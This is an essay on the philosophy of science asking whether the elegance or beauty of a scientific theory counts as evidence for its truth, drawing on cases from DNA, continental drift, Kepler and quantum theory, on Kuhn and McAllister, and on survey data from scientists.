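# "Too good not to be true": elegance as evidence for a theory, and its limits

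## What the slogan claims and where it comes from

Scientists judge a theory first by how well it agrees with what they observe (its empirical adequacy). Many also judge it by something closer to taste, calling one theory beautiful, elegant or simple and another ugly or contrived. Some have held that a theory's beauty is itself a reason to think it true. Whether they are right matters most when observation gives little help, either because the decisive experiment is decades away or because two rival theories fit the data equally well. Fundamental physics has arguably been in that position for some forty years, so most of the recent argument is about physics, though scientists in many other fields also judge theories by their beauty.

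A famous variant of the phrase "too good not to be true" comes from biology. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick, working in Cambridge, built a metal model of the DNA molecule as a double helix, with two chains wound around a common axis and joined by pairs of chemical bases. Rosalind Franklin, at King's College London, had made X-ray measurements of DNA, and Watson feared that she would object. According to his memoir *The Double Helix* (1968), she agreed at once and, like almost everyone else, "accepted the fact that the structure was too pretty not to be true".

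Watson's word is "pretty", although later writers tend to strengthen it. The philosopher Milena Ivanova, in *Aesthetic Values in Science*, has "too beautiful". More important, Watson attributes the thought to Franklin, who died in 1958, ten years before the book came out, and could not confirm or correct it. Watson also gives measurements as a reason for her agreement. In his next sentence, he writes that the X-ray evidence had already been pushing her towards a helix before she heard of the model, and that her own data required the backbone of the molecule to be on the outside, where the model had it.

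Watson and Crick had used nearly the same phrase about their own work a little earlier. Over lunch, having just worked out the positions of the atoms, they told each other that "a structure this pretty just had to exist". This is a purer case of treating elegance as evidence, because they had checked that the atoms would fit but had not yet made the serious comparison with the X-ray data. Awkwardly, Watson's memoir also calls a discarded structure beautiful. At about this time, the chemist Linus Pauling wrote to ask for details of what Watson calls "the beautiful new structure", which Watson had described in a letter to a colleague. In that earlier structure, each base paired with its own kind, and by Watson's count the idea had lasted twenty-four hours.

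The geologist Fred Vine drew a stronger conclusion from less evidence. According to *Geoscientist*'s obituary (2025), he is best known for an idea of 1963 about magnetic patterns on the ocean floor, which led to the general acceptance of continental drift, the theory that the continents move. But he had believed in drift since he was about fourteen or younger. He was relying on a single page of a school textbook, which took no side, and on how neatly the coasts of Africa and South America fit together. Miyata-Sturm, in *Aesthetic Considerations in the Development of Plate Tectonics* (2024), quotes his explanation: "I decided it had to be true; it was too simple and elegant". Vine turned out to be right, but nobody has recorded how many other schoolchildren were as sure of equally neat ideas that were wrong.

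In *Lost in Math?* (2019), the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield warns readers to beware of the slogan "too good not to be true", which he treats as a temptation. His essay reviews *Lost in Math*, in which the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that the pursuit of mathematical beauty has led fundamental physics astray. Butterfield disagrees with parts of the book, but he bases his warning on three limitations that he grants a scientist must admit when selecting a theory for its beauty. The judgement of beauty is made "by our lights", meaning that it depends on what past successes have taught a community to admire. It is also fallible, and it has no logical or otherwise secure connection with the theory's being true.

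Fallibility is different from the lack of a secure connection. A cheap thermometer is fallible, but there is a known physical reason why its reading goes up when the room gets warmer, so someone who relies on it can say why it mostly works and when it will not. On Butterfield's view, no such account is available for beauty. His wording still allows for an insecure connection, however, and everything in his list is compatible with a loose tendency for beautiful theories to do better than ugly ones.

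### Choosing between theories

Appeals to beauty belong to theory choice, the process of deciding which of several rival theories to believe, use or work on. They matter particularly in cases of underdetermination, where the available evidence does not decide between the rivals. Continental drift is an example. In the early twentieth century, geologists knew that related animals and fossils turn up on continents now separated by oceans. Drift explained this by saying that the continents had once been joined, while the orthodox view explained it with land bridges that had since sunk. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit, whom Miyata-Sturm quotes, thought that the orthodox view could generally explain such facts "equally well, even if less neatly". Miyata-Sturm takes "neatly" as a sign that neatness counted for something, but du Toit himself concluded that these facts could not settle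 the matter and that the geological evidence would have to.

Butterfield regards it as sensible, even mandatory, to use other criteria when the evidence runs out. On one modest view, beauty can serve as a heuristic, a rule of thumb that helps in a search without guaranteeing the result. Physics students learn similar heuristics early. When a problem is hard, they look for a symmetry that reduces the number of variables, which often makes the problem tractable.

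The standard list of criteria comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977). There are five:

- accuracy, or agreement with observation
- consistency, both internal and with other accepted theories
- scope, the breadth of what the theory covers
- simplicity
- fruitfulness, the tendency to disclose new phenomena or new relations among known ones

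Kuhn thought these criteria give scientists a shared basis for choosing between theories. His main point, however, was that they do not amount to an algorithm that would pick the best theory given the data. Scientists who agree on all the criteria can still disagree about what one of them means in a particular case, or about how much weight each should get when two conflict.

Simplicity illustrates the first difficulty. Astronomers once explained irregularities in the orbits of the known planets by positing another planet, Neptune. This added an object to their picture of the solar system but let them keep the existing laws of motion. In *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Aesthetics in Particle Physics*, the particle physicist Johannes Branahl (2024) uses this case to distinguish simplicity in what a theory says exists from simplicity in its principles, and notes that one usually cannot increase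 both at once.

Philosophers are still working out what Kuhn's point means. Some have modelled the criteria as voters that rank the theories, and have run into versions of Arrow's theorem, a result in voting theory that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, proposes that scientists instead grade each theory on each criterion, then combine the grades by a method borrowed from voting theory. The procedure is definite, but scientists who grade differently can follow it and rationally choose different theories.

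Only one of Kuhn's five criteria, simplicity, is plainly aesthetic, meaning that scientists call a theory beautiful for having it and prefer the theory for that reason. So even someone who takes beauty seriously has the other four criteria to weigh against it. Kuhn's argument applies to simplicity as much as to the rest, so an appeal to beauty will not reliably settle a disagreement that the evidence has left open.

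### Five words for beauty

Physicists often call a theory beautiful for its simplicity, symmetry, elegance, inevitability or naturalness. Branahl warns that none of these words has a uniform definition, and physicists do use them loosely. The senses relevant here are as follows.

Simplicity means having few assumptions, few kinds of thing or few adjustable numbers. The word covers two different demands. The first is that when two theories explain the same observations, we should prefer the one that assumes less. This is Ockham's razor, and even Hossenfelder, in *When Beauty Gets in the Way of Science*, an essay for *Nautilus* (2019), calls it good scientific practice. The second is that the laws of nature should be simple in themselves, whether or not anyone has a simpler theory to offer. Stephen Hawking made this demand when he called the Standard Model "ugly and ad hoc". The Standard Model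 is the well-tested theory of the known elementary particles and the forces between them, except gravity. Hawking complained that it contains 24 numbers that nobody can derive from first principles. Branahl replies that no simpler alternative has appeared in over half a century, while experiments keep confirming the model to the highest precision. Hossenfelder sees no deep reason why nature should be simple in this second way, and of the two demands she counts only this one as an argument from beauty.

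Symmetry has the most exact meaning of the five. A symmetry is a transformation that leaves a system unchanged, such as rotating a perfect sphere. In 1964 the physicist Murray Gell-Mann used a more abstract symmetry to organize hundreds of particles that physicists had thought were elementary. He could treat them all as combinations of three constituents, which he called quarks.

A theory is elegant if many results, often unexpected, follow from a few assumptions. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is the usual example. Its handful of principles imply the slow shift in Mercury's orbit, the bending of starlight, gravitational waves, black holes and the expansion of the universe, the last of which surprised Einstein.

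Inevitability is the sense that no part of a theory could be different. The physicist Steven Weinberg compared it to the feeling, on hearing a piece of music, that "nothing in the work could be changed". In the Standard Model, for example, assuming a certain symmetry among quarks determines the form of the strong nuclear force. Branahl points out that this inevitability is conditional, because nobody can prove that nature had to have the symmetry.

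Naturalness is the demand that a theory's parameters, the numbers it takes from measurement, should not need delicate and unexplained adjustment. Physicists call the failure of naturalness fine-tuning. Butterfield illustrates it with a bit of arithmetic. Suppose that a theory gives a small number *p* as the difference between two large ones:

*p* = *q* − *r*, where *q* = 1,000,000.000001 and *r* = 1,000,000

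Then *p* is 0.000001. Increasing *q* by one part in a trillion, a change that shows up only in its thirteenth digit, doubles *p*. The equation gives the right value for *p* only because two seemingly unrelated numbers match almost perfectly, and physicists feel that such a match ought to have an explanation. Butterfield treats this as one of three ideas that go under the name. A broader one is that a fundamental parameter should have some explanation and not be a brute coincidence. A more precise one is that its value should be typical, for instance not too improbable, by the standards of some definite theory. Hossenfelder's blunter version is that pure numbers in a theory should be close to one.

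These words apply at different stages. Branahl observes that a physicist can look for simplicity and symmetry while still deciding what theory to write down, but elegance and inevitability emerge only after someone has drawn out the consequences. Branahl doesn't place naturalness in either group, and it doesn't fit neatly into one. A theorist can ask for it in advance, but can check for it only after working out how the measured quantities depend on the parameters.

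Someone who calls a theory elegant has already seen at least some of its results, and has often seen them match known facts. Their sense of its elegance may therefore be partly a response to its success, and counting the elegance as further evidence would count that success twice. When Watson and Crick praised the prettiness of their DNA structure at lunch, they already knew that it accounted for the puzzling match between the quantities of certain bases and that it suggested how genes might copy themselves. It is hard to say how much of their admiration was independent of those successes.

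### Four claims of rising strength

"Beauty is a guide to truth" can mean several things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. Ivanova distinguishes a motivational role for beauty (it draws people into science), a heuristic role and an epistemic role, in which beauty bears on whether a theory is true. For deciding what a particular appeal to beauty is worth, a slightly finer scale is useful:

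- The discovery claim: a sense of beauty helps scientists find good theories.
- The pursuit claim: the beauty of a theory is a reason to work on it, without yet believing it.
- The probability claim: a theory's beauty makes it more likely to be true.
- The belief claim: beauty can justify believing a theory without supporting data, or even against the data.

Each claim is stronger than the one before, and one can consistently accept a weaker claim while rejecting a stronger one. A scientist might work on an elegant theory because its equations are easy to solve and its predictions are therefore easy to test, while thinking it no more likely to be true than its rivals. Someone else might accept that beauty makes a theory slightly more probable, but still think that an improbable theory remains improbable after that small increase.

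The famous quotations fall at very different points on this scale. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote the most warmly about beauty but claimed rather little for it as evidence. Ivanova quotes his view that scientists study nature because they take pleasure in it, which is a claim about motives. Poincaré also described how a mathematician's unconscious mind produces combinations of ideas, and how the aesthetic sense "plays the part of the delicate sieve", letting through only the most beautiful. This is the discovery claim, and he made it mainly about mathematics. He added that the useful combinations are precisely the most beautiful ones, but a useful combination still needs a proof.

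By contrast, Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote in 1980 of having great confidence in a theory because of its beauty, "quite independently of its detailed successes", and of an "overpowering belief" that its foundations must be correct whether or not it agrees with observation. In a passage that opens Miyata-Sturm's *Aesthetic Feelings in Scientific Reasoning* (2024), Dirac said of general relativity that "the real foundations come from the great beauty of the theory", and that these foundations are stronger than experimental support alone could provide. This is a plain statement of the belief claim. Branahl notes that Dirac was already telling theorists in 1939 to strive for mathematical beauty and to prefer it to simplicity where the two conflict. But Dirac risked little by saying this about general relativity in 1980, because the theory had been passing observational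 tests for some sixty years.

Werner Heisenberg, another of the founders, made a similar remark: if nature leads physicists to mathematical forms of great simplicity and beauty, "we cannot help thinking that they ...". Ivanova reads this as a defence of an intrinsic tie between truth and beauty. Taken literally, though, the remark only describes a compulsion to believe. The belief claim follows only if that compulsion is trustworthy, which is the point in dispute.

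The astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar's view is harder to classify. He held that a theory developed by a scientist with an exceptional aesthetic sense "can turn out to be true even if", when first formulated, it appeared not to be. This supports a version of the pursuit claim, that it may be a mistake to drop a beautiful theory at the first sign of trouble. It sounds like support for believing such a theory against the data, but he claims only that the theory "can" turn out to be true, and so can an ugly theory that at first appears false.

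Weinberg's remarks on inevitability describe what the beauty of a physical theory is like. Someone could agree with all of them and still deny that beauty has any bearing on truth, so the remarks do not belong on the scale.

The clearest statement of the probability claim comes from a geologist, Émile Argand. Writing in support of continental drift, he said that the elegance with which the theory explained facts unknown when it was first proposed was "certainly a strong point in its favour". He conceded that, strictly speaking, none of these facts proved drift. He thus treated elegance as evidence for the theory rather than proof of it. This position is more careful than Dirac's and much easier to defend, although Argand too was praising a theory that facts already supported.

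### What physicists mean by it

Butterfield and Hossenfelder disagree about how many physicists hold the stronger claims. Butterfield accepts her argument that judgements of beauty depend on history and often go wrong, but he denies that this is news to the people she criticises. He says that those who appeal to beauty "advocate no more than a historically conditioned, and fallible, heuristic", and that Hossenfelder takes them to be "more gung-ho, more naïve" than they are.

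He has some evidence for this. Butterfield reports that string theorists defend their theory, which treats particles as vibrations of tiny strings, mostly on technical grounds, such as the calculations about black holes that it makes possible. They agree that it is very complicated, although it is the popular example of a theory that survives because it is beautiful. The Nobel laureates Weinberg and Frank Wilczek also told Hossenfelder that they were sympathetic to the view that scientific revolutions overturn scientists' ideas of what is beautiful, so they were hardly treating their own taste as infallible.

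Dirac, however, did not sound as if he considered beauty a fallible heuristic. Hossenfelder's book also quotes John Schwarz, one of the creators of string theory, as thinking that the theory's beauty meant it "had to be pointing to something deep". Butterfield replies that such remarks date from twenty or thirty years before his review and that many practitioners would no longer argue that way. He may well be right, but some physicists did hold the naïve view, and the dispute is partly about how many still do.

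The two are also talking past each other to some extent. Hossenfelder's main charge in the *Nautilus* essay is that physicists use beauty to decide which theories deserve further study, and that it doesn't work as a guide to new laws of nature, rather than that they believe beautiful theories without evidence. On the scale above, she is attacking the discovery and pursuit claims. She points to decades of experiments that have looked for particles invented to make the Standard Model prettier and have found none. She also cites a 2016 essay in which three physicists argued for a larger collider because their own theory, natural in a specific sense, predicts particles the collider could reach. Someone can make that argument while holding the theory quite tentatively.

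Butterfield's reply doesn't really answer this charge. Hossenfelder objects to how often the heuristic fails and to the consequences of those failures, while Butterfield grants that it is fallible, which is true of every heuristic. A physicist could accept all three of his limitations and still choose projects exactly as before.

The word "heuristic" adds to the confusion because people use it for claims of different strengths. Sometimes it means an aid to finding or selecting ideas. But Miyata-Sturm, who defends the scientists' practice, calls aesthetic pleasure a good but fallible heuristic for the approximate truth of a theory, which is the probability claim. Butterfield himself writes that communal judgements of beauty play a role in which theory scientists "endorse" as well as which they pursue. So a physicist who says that beauty is only a heuristic may have conceded a great deal or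 almost nothing. We can find out which by asking whether the physicist would bet more on the beautiful theory than on an ugly one with the same evidence.

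## Whose sense of beauty is being used

Anyone who favors a theory because it is beautiful is trusting somebody's taste, and if Butterfield's first limitation holds, past successes have shaped that taste. In *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996), the philosopher James McAllister worked out in detail how this might happen.

He starts from two observations about the history of science. First, he says that every feature scientists have found attractive in theories at one time has left them indifferent or displeased them at other times. Second, a feature's reputation seems to rise and fall with the success of the theories that have it.

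McAllister explains both by a process he calls the aesthetic induction:

1. A scientific community judges how well its current and recent theories agree with observation.
2. It gives each aesthetic feature, such as a kind of symmetry, a weight proportional to the success of the theories that had it. The features and their weights together make up the community's aesthetic canon.
3. It finds a new theory beautiful to the extent that the theory has the heavily weighted features, and it expects such a theory to do well.
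4. As more theories succeed or fail, it adjusts the weights.

McAllister compares this to a bank that lends to people who resemble past borrowers who repaid their loans. Only a track record could suggest that good theories tend to be symmetrical. Agreement with the data is different because it is part of what "good" means here, so nobody needs to survey past theories to learn that good theories have it. McAllister thinks scientists mostly acquire their preferences without noticing.

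### A toy example

Suppose that a branch of physics has had three recent theories. Two were visualizable, meaning that physicists could picture what they described as something familiar, like billiard balls or water waves. On a scale of empirical success from 0 to 1, these two scored 0.9 and 0.7. The third was abstract, offering equations but no picture, and scored only 0.3. If the weight of a feature is just the average score of the theories that had it, then:

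weight of visualizability = (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.8

weight of abstractness = 0.3

Now someone proposes a new abstract theory. The community finds it ugly, but tests it anyway, and it scores 0.95, better than any of the others. The weight of abstractness goes up:

weight of abstractness = (0.3 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.625

This is still below 0.8, so a new visualizable theory with no evidence behind it would look more beautiful than the most successful theory the field has ever had. If further abstract theories also score 0.95, the weight for abstractness rises to 0.733, then 0.788, then 0.82. Abstractness overtakes visualizability only after four successes in a row, counting the first.

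McAllister expects this kind of lag. Taste changes more slowly than the evidence, so a really new theory will usually look ugly for a while. He quotes the physicist Jeremy Bernstein's remark that the obviously beautiful is "more often than not an extension of the familiar". He also allows that scientists may give recent theories more weight than old ones, which would shorten the lag. If the physicists in the example forgot their old, failed abstract theory, the weight of abstractness would jump straight to 0.95.

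The original 0.3 in the example came from a single theory. If that one failure discourages people from proposing abstract theories, they will rarely find out that it was unrepresentative. McAllister describes the opposite case, in which a success makes a feature fashionable, theorists produce more theories with that feature, and any that succeed make it more fashionable. In both cases, a community's existing taste influences which theories it proposes, and therefore the track record it learns from.

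### Ellipses and atoms

In 1609 the astronomer Johannes Kepler announced that the planets move around the sun in ellipses. He had tried one curve after another against the observations of Mars made by his former employer, Tycho Brahe. Astronomers had built their theories out of circles since antiquity, and they regarded the ellipse as a distorted circle, whereas we would call the circle a special case of an ellipse. Brahe had told Kepler in 1599 that planetary orbits must consist entirely of circular motions, since otherwise they would be less simple and could not repeat evenly for ever. In 1607 the astronomer David Fabricius, who knew of Kepler's work, wrote that the ellipse seemed more absurd the more he thought about it. He begged Kepler to keep the circle and account for the discrepancy with another epicycle, a small circle whose centre travels along a larger one.

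Peter Crüger, a professor of mathematics at Danzig, is the best witness for a change of mind. In 1624 he hoped that God would provide a theory of Mars other than Kepler's. Three years later, Kepler published tables for predicting the positions of the planets, which proved very accurate, even for Mercury, the planet that had given astronomers the most trouble. By 1629 Crüger was studying a book of Kepler's that he had thrown aside many times, and reported that he was "no longer repelled by the elliptical form of the planetary orbits". Galileo knew Kepler's work but still insisted on circles in 1632.

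These letters are good evidence that a theory's success can wear down distaste for it, but weaker evidence that success creates a new liking, because Crüger did not call ellipses beautiful. Four centuries later, the physicist Matt Strassler (2023), in *Is Einstein's Theory of General Relativity Truly Elegant?*, still describes circular orbits as "far more elegant" than the near-ellipses that planets follow. Physicists' admiration seems to have moved from the shape of the orbits to Newton's law of gravity, from which the ellipses follow.

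Quantum theory fits McAllister's account better. Around 1900, physicists pictured light as a wave in a medium and, a little later, the atom as a tiny solar system. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg produced a theory of the atom, matrix mechanics, that related measurable quantities to one another without giving a picture of the atom. Erwin Schrödinger said he was "discouraged not to say repelled" because the theory could not be visualized. He soon developed an alternative, wave mechanics, which let physicists imagine a particle as a packet of waves. According to a historian McAllister quotes, Max Planck, Albert Einstein and Max von Laue were delighted to be spared the "nasty and ugly" matrices.

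The two theories turned out to be logically equivalent, so neither made better predictions. Most physicists preferred wave mechanics, partly because they liked the picture and partly because they already knew the mathematics.

Suppose that a single photon, a particle of light, meets a half-silvered mirror that can either reflect it or let it through. If there is a photographic plate on each path, the photon shows up on only one. But if mirrors bring the two paths back together, an interference pattern appears, as if the photon had taken both. Nothing in everyday life behaves in both ways, and most physicists gave up trying to imagine something that did.

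Their taste then changed as well. In 1966 the historian of physics Max Jammer called quantum theory "an imposing intellectual structure of great beauty". In 1984 the science writer John Gribbin complained that the wave picture, which Schrödinger had considered essential, was a "cozy illusion" that had kept generations of students from understanding atoms properly.

However, most of the people McAllister lists as displeased never changed their minds. Schrödinger was calling for visualizable theories again in the 1950s, and Einstein never accepted that a fundamental theory could leave events to chance. So a community's canon can change even when many of its members' tastes don't, because younger people learn from a different set of successes.

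### Does success really make a theory beautiful?

The Standard Model is an awkward case for this account, because if physicists come to love theories that work, they should love this one by now. Ivanova points out that its enormous success has not made them appreciate complexity more than simplicity, and that they still hope for a grander, more unified theory. She raises the same objection about mathematics, where the success of computer-assisted proofs has not led mathematicians to like complicated proofs.

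McAllister could reply that taste lags behind success, but that reply is becoming hard to believe. Jammer praised quantum theory about forty years after matrix mechanics, and the Standard Model has been in place for roughly fifty years.

A better reply is that physicists do love parts of the Standard Model. Nick Spencer's *Beauty is truth* (2022), a report for the religion and society think tank Theos, draws on interviews with British scientists. One physicist mentioned mugs at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, that are printed with the model's central equation, and called this "an image of beauty". Another thought that Dirac would have found modern physics very ugly because it contains "so much arbitrariness". Physicists seem to love the model's symmetries but not its long list of unexplained numbers. The aesthetic induction doesn't explain this difference, since the model's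 success should raise the weight physicists give to both. Something besides past success must be making some features easier to love than others.

The philosopher Ulianov Montano argues, as Ivanova reports, that simplicity and unity have been "historical constants", which scientists have wanted all along, whether or not their best theories had them. McAllister's partial answer is to distinguish the preference for more simplicity over less, which may be stable, from the question of what kind of simplicity to look for, which changes with experience. For example, astronomers before and after Kepler all wanted simple orbits, but the earlier ones counted only circles as simple. This preserves his view that taste changes, but it concedes that one part of taste has some other source.

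A third objection draws on what psychologists call the mere exposure effect, in which people tend to like things more just because they have met them before. Ivanova takes McAllister's account to rely on this effect. *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes a well-known demonstration by the psychologist James Cutting. In 2003, he briefly showed students famous and lesser-known Impressionist paintings, showing the lesser-known ones four times as often. Afterwards, these students preferred the lesser-known paintings more often than students who had not seen the series did.

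Meskin and his colleagues tested whether repeated exposure would also make people like bad paintings more. They used landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, and by Thomas Kinkade, whose work one reviewer had called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". People liked the Kinkades less after repeated exposure. They came to like the Millais paintings more, according to a University of Leeds announcement, *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* Matthew Kieran, one of the experimenters, concluded that quality "remains in the picture" as well as familiarity.

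Ivanova infers that familiarity alone cannot explain what scientists find beautiful. That seems right, but McAllister didn't quite claim that it could. He writes that mulling over a new theory is not enough, and that the community must also change its canon in response to the theory's success. A theory that fails should therefore stay ugly, however familiar it becomes. The experiment had nothing corresponding to a theory's success or failure in tests, so it hardly bears on this part of his account. It counts more against the view that physicists will come to find any theory beautiful if they teach it for long enough.

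The aesthetic induction probably explains part of a community's sense of beauty. It explains why the community's taste tends to follow its past successes, but not why the community comes to value some features of a successful theory and not others. Whether the community is justified in relying on taste learned this way is a separate question, which depends on whether past successes are a good guide to future ones.

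### Too absurd to be true

Scientists also reject theories for seeming absurd, and what seems absurd depends on the period too. Brahe's argument against Copernicus is a good example because he reasoned correctly.

If the Earth moves around the sun, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year as we look at them from different places. This shift is called annual parallax, and nobody could see any. Copernicus replied that the stars are so far away that the Earth's whole orbit is like a point in comparison. But to the naked eye the stars look like small round dots. As *Nautilus* explains in *The Popular Creation Story of Astronomy Is Wrong*, astronomers since Ptolemy had put the more prominent ones at between a twentieth and a tenth of the width of the moon. A tenth of the moon's width is about three minutes of arc, where a minute is a sixtieth of a degree. Simple geometry then gives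 the size of the star:

true width of star / width of Earth's orbit = apparent width of star / shift over six months

If the shift was less than one minute of arc, too small to notice, then a star that looks three minutes wide must be more than three times as wide as the Earth's entire orbit. The stars need not be so far away if the Earth stands still. Brahe calculated that they would then be similar in size to the other heavenly bodies, whereas on Copernicus's view even the smallest star would dwarf the sun (Graney 2011).

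Brahe found this too implausible to accept. The historian Albert Van Helden, quoted in Graney (2020), considers his logic "impeccable" and his measurements "above reproach". Some Copernicans could only answer that even giant stars are nothing compared with an infinite God. In 1614 Johann Georg Locher, a student at Ingolstadt, added the objection that the Copernican system was inelegant, because the vast distance of the stars served no purpose except to explain away the missing parallax (*Science Against Copernicus in the Age of Galileo*, *Church Life Journal*). This was a reasonable appeal to simplicity, but it counted against the Copernican view that the Earth orbits the Sun, which was correct.

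The dots turned out to be an illusion caused by light spreading in the eye and the air, and a star's actual angular width is far smaller. Brahe could not have known this without a telescope. His sense of what was absurd was also unreliable, since some stars, such as Betelgeuse, are wider than the Earth's orbit.

Aristotle made a similar argument about light. In *On the Soul*, he rejects the earlier philosopher Empedocles's view that light travels from place to place. Aristotle concedes that we might not notice it moving over a short distance, but he thinks it is too much to suppose that we miss its movement all the way from the eastern horizon to the western. If nothing can move that fast, then light doesn't move. But light crosses a distance equal to the width of the Earth in about four hundredths of a second, and nothing else in Aristotle's experience came near that speed. The first good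 evidence that light takes time to travel came in 1676, when the Danish astronomer Ole Rømer studied the timing of eclipses of one of Jupiter's moons.

Each man made a valid argument in which one premise was simply what a well-informed person of the time could accept. Although neither was exactly talking about beauty, "too good not to be true" relies on the same kind of premise, that a theory this elegant could hardly be false. A scientist's confidence in that premise can only come from the theories that scientist happens to know. Scientists' sense of what needs explaining also changes. Butterfield mentions that Kepler looked for a geometrical reason for the sizes of the planets' orbits, which we now regard as accidents of the solar system's history.

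### One period, several tastes

Scientists living at the same time don't share a single taste either. Particle physicists, for example, disagree about what to simplify. Supersymmetry is a proposed symmetry between two classes of particles that differ in spin, a quantum property loosely like rotation. Many physicists find this single added principle beautiful, but it gives every known type of particle a partner in the other class and, as Branahl points out, can have up to 105 adjustable numbers. Grand unified theories combine the symmetries behind the three forces in the Standard Model into one larger symmetry, but one version needs 45 force-carrying particles, compared with 12 in the Standard Model. Other physicists prefer "minimal models", which add as few new particles as possible, and accept less attractive principles.

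In Branahl's view, each side can claim simplicity, one for its principles and the other for its list of particles. The evidence so far supports none of these theories, so it can't settle which kind of simplicity matters. Someone who says that the simplest theory is probably true has to first decide which kind to count, because that determines which theory is simplest.

What seems simple also depends on what a person already knows. Branahl recalls the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's comparison of a physicist's equation with the plain words "it oozes". A lawyer would find the words simpler, but a physicist would find the equation simpler. The mathematician John von Neumann thought simplicity was "largely a matter of historical background, of previous conditioning".

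Even for general relativity, the standard example of an elegant theory, elegance depends on how one looks at it. Einstein's 1915 equation needed no new constants of nature, but Strassler points out that the version that turned out to describe the universe has an extra term, whose size astronomers had to measure. If string theory is right, the full equation has infinitely many terms, and it looks simple to us only because gravity is weak nearly everywhere, which makes all but a few of them negligible.

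Biologists often have different tastes. Ivanova cites Stephen Jay Gould, who saw beauty in complicated, unrepeatable accidents of history as well as in simple mathematical principles. But she adds that someone can enjoy complexity in living things and still want a simple theory of them.

There are now survey figures on this. In 2021 a team that included the sociologist Brandon Vaidyanathan approached 22,840 physicists and biologists in India, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, and 3,442 of them completed the questionnaire. Jacobi, Varga and Vaidyanathan (2022), in *Aesthetic experiences and flourishing in science*, used the answers to study scientists' well-being. Spencer reports what the respondents associated with beauty in their work:

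| Feature | Physicists | Biologists |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 68% | 43% |
| Symmetry | 61% | 29% |
| Complexity | 37% | 54% |
| Elegance | 65% | 54% |
| Hidden order or patterns | 63% | 57% |
| Inner logic of systems | 62% | 58% |

The differences are large for simplicity and symmetry, the two features physicists cite most often when they call a theory beautiful. But the question was about scientific work in general, so a biologist who chose complexity may have been thinking of a cell under a microscope rather than a theory, which is the distinction Ivanova makes.

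### What scientists believe about beauty and truth

The same survey asked whether beauty is a guide to truth, and more scientists said no than yes. Spencer reports that 27% agreed that mathematical beauty is a good indicator of scientific truth, while 34% disagreed. Vaidyanathan adds in his own summary, *Beauty in Science*, that 23% thought elegant theories more likely to be correct than inelegant ones, while 39% did not. Physicists were more favourable than biologists on both questions, but most physicists still did not agree. When the team asked physicists about Dirac's claim that beautiful equations matter more than agreement with experiment, 9% agreed and 70% disagreed.

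This gives Butterfield some support against Hossenfelder, since very few physicists seem to be as extreme as Dirac, but it doesn't settle their dispute. Only about 15% of the scientists approached took part, although the team had presented the survey as a study of work and well-being so that it wouldn't attract mainly lovers of beauty. More important, Hossenfelder was complaining about the few physicists who have to choose between untested fundamental theories, and these figures don't separate them from the rest.

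Beauty may also sway scientists who reject the general principle that it indicates truth. In the same survey, 42% said that encountering beauty in their work gave them more confidence in their results, and 35% said that it made them think they were on the right road to the truth. Only 13% said that it led them to think they should re-check their work. Some of that beauty was surely in experiments and data, where a clean result may deserve more confidence.

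### Is it merely subjective?

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem called judgements of simplicity and elegance "essentially subjective, contingent, and variable with time, with schools, and with persons" (quoted by Ivanova). There is some evidence for the variation between persons. In *Individual differences in scientists' aesthetic disposition, aesthetic experiences, and aesthetic sensitivity*, Jacobi, Varga and colleagues (2024) used the same survey and found that how often scientists experience beauty, wonder and awe in their work is related to their personality. Those more open to new experience, for instance, report them more often.

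Butterfield thinks "subjective" is an unhelpful word here, because the judgements that affect which theories scientists endorse or work on are those a whole community shares. One physicist's private enthusiasms matter much less. He also cites Kuhn's 1977 essay, which points out that the word has two meanings. If someone says they enjoyed a film, nobody can argue with them, short of accusing them of lying. But if they say it was a potboiler, a friend can disagree, and the two can compare it with other films and give reasons. Kuhn thought choosing a theory is like the second case. Scientists who call a theory simple can be asked what is simple about it and whether a rival is simpler in some other respect, and they may change their minds.

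This is a good reply to the charge that beauty is just a private feeling. But a judgement can be shared and open to discussion and still be wrong, as most astronomers' preference for circles was. Discussion also tends to leave unexamined whatever all the participants take for granted.

Nor does wide agreement add as much as it seems to. If a hundred people independently reach the same conclusion, that can be strong evidence. But physicists who agree that a theory is beautiful have mostly learned from the same textbooks and the same famous successes, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. There is a standard formula for a simple version of this problem. If *n* judges are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, then their average opinion is only as reliable as that of this many independent judges:

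*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 100 judges and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about 2. Adding another thousand judges would make almost no difference, because the result cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here. Nobody has measured the correlation for physicists' sense of beauty, so 0.5 is only an illustration, but it is hard to believe that the true correlation is close to zero.

Planck, Einstein and von Laue, three of the best physicists alive at the time, all welcomed wave mechanics. They had all learned their physics from classical theories that offered a picture of what they described, so their agreement was good evidence of what had worked in classical physics but much weaker evidence of what electrons are like.

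## Reasons for and against expecting beautiful theories to be true

Beauty cannot guarantee truth, because two theories can both be beautiful and contradict each other. Physicists have admired both Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's, but at most one of them can be right. Newton's theory implies that if the sun suddenly moved, its pull on the Earth would change at once, while Einstein's implies that the change would take about eight minutes to reach us. An ugly theory can also be true. If we add an accurate list of the heights of Scottish mountains to any true theory, however beautiful, the result is ugly but still true.

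The same reasoning limits how probable beauty can make a theory. When theories exclude one another, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. So if ten such theories are equally beautiful and explain the same facts, their average probability is at most 10%, and someone who believes the first one they hear will usually be wrong.

In *Epistemic Engagement, Aesthetic Value & Scientific Practice*, Currie uses a thought experiment to separate beauty from truth. Brahe and Kepler, who have studied the heavens equally hard, are watching the same sunrise. Brahe sees the sun moving around a stationary Earth, and Kepler sees the horizon dipping away from a stationary sun. Currie argues that neither man's experience would be richer or poorer in a world where Brahe's theory was correct. What they find beautiful depends on what they believe and how much work they have put in, and only indirectly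 on whether they are right, so beauty can be a sign of truth only if something connects the two.

### The loveliest explanation and the likeliest

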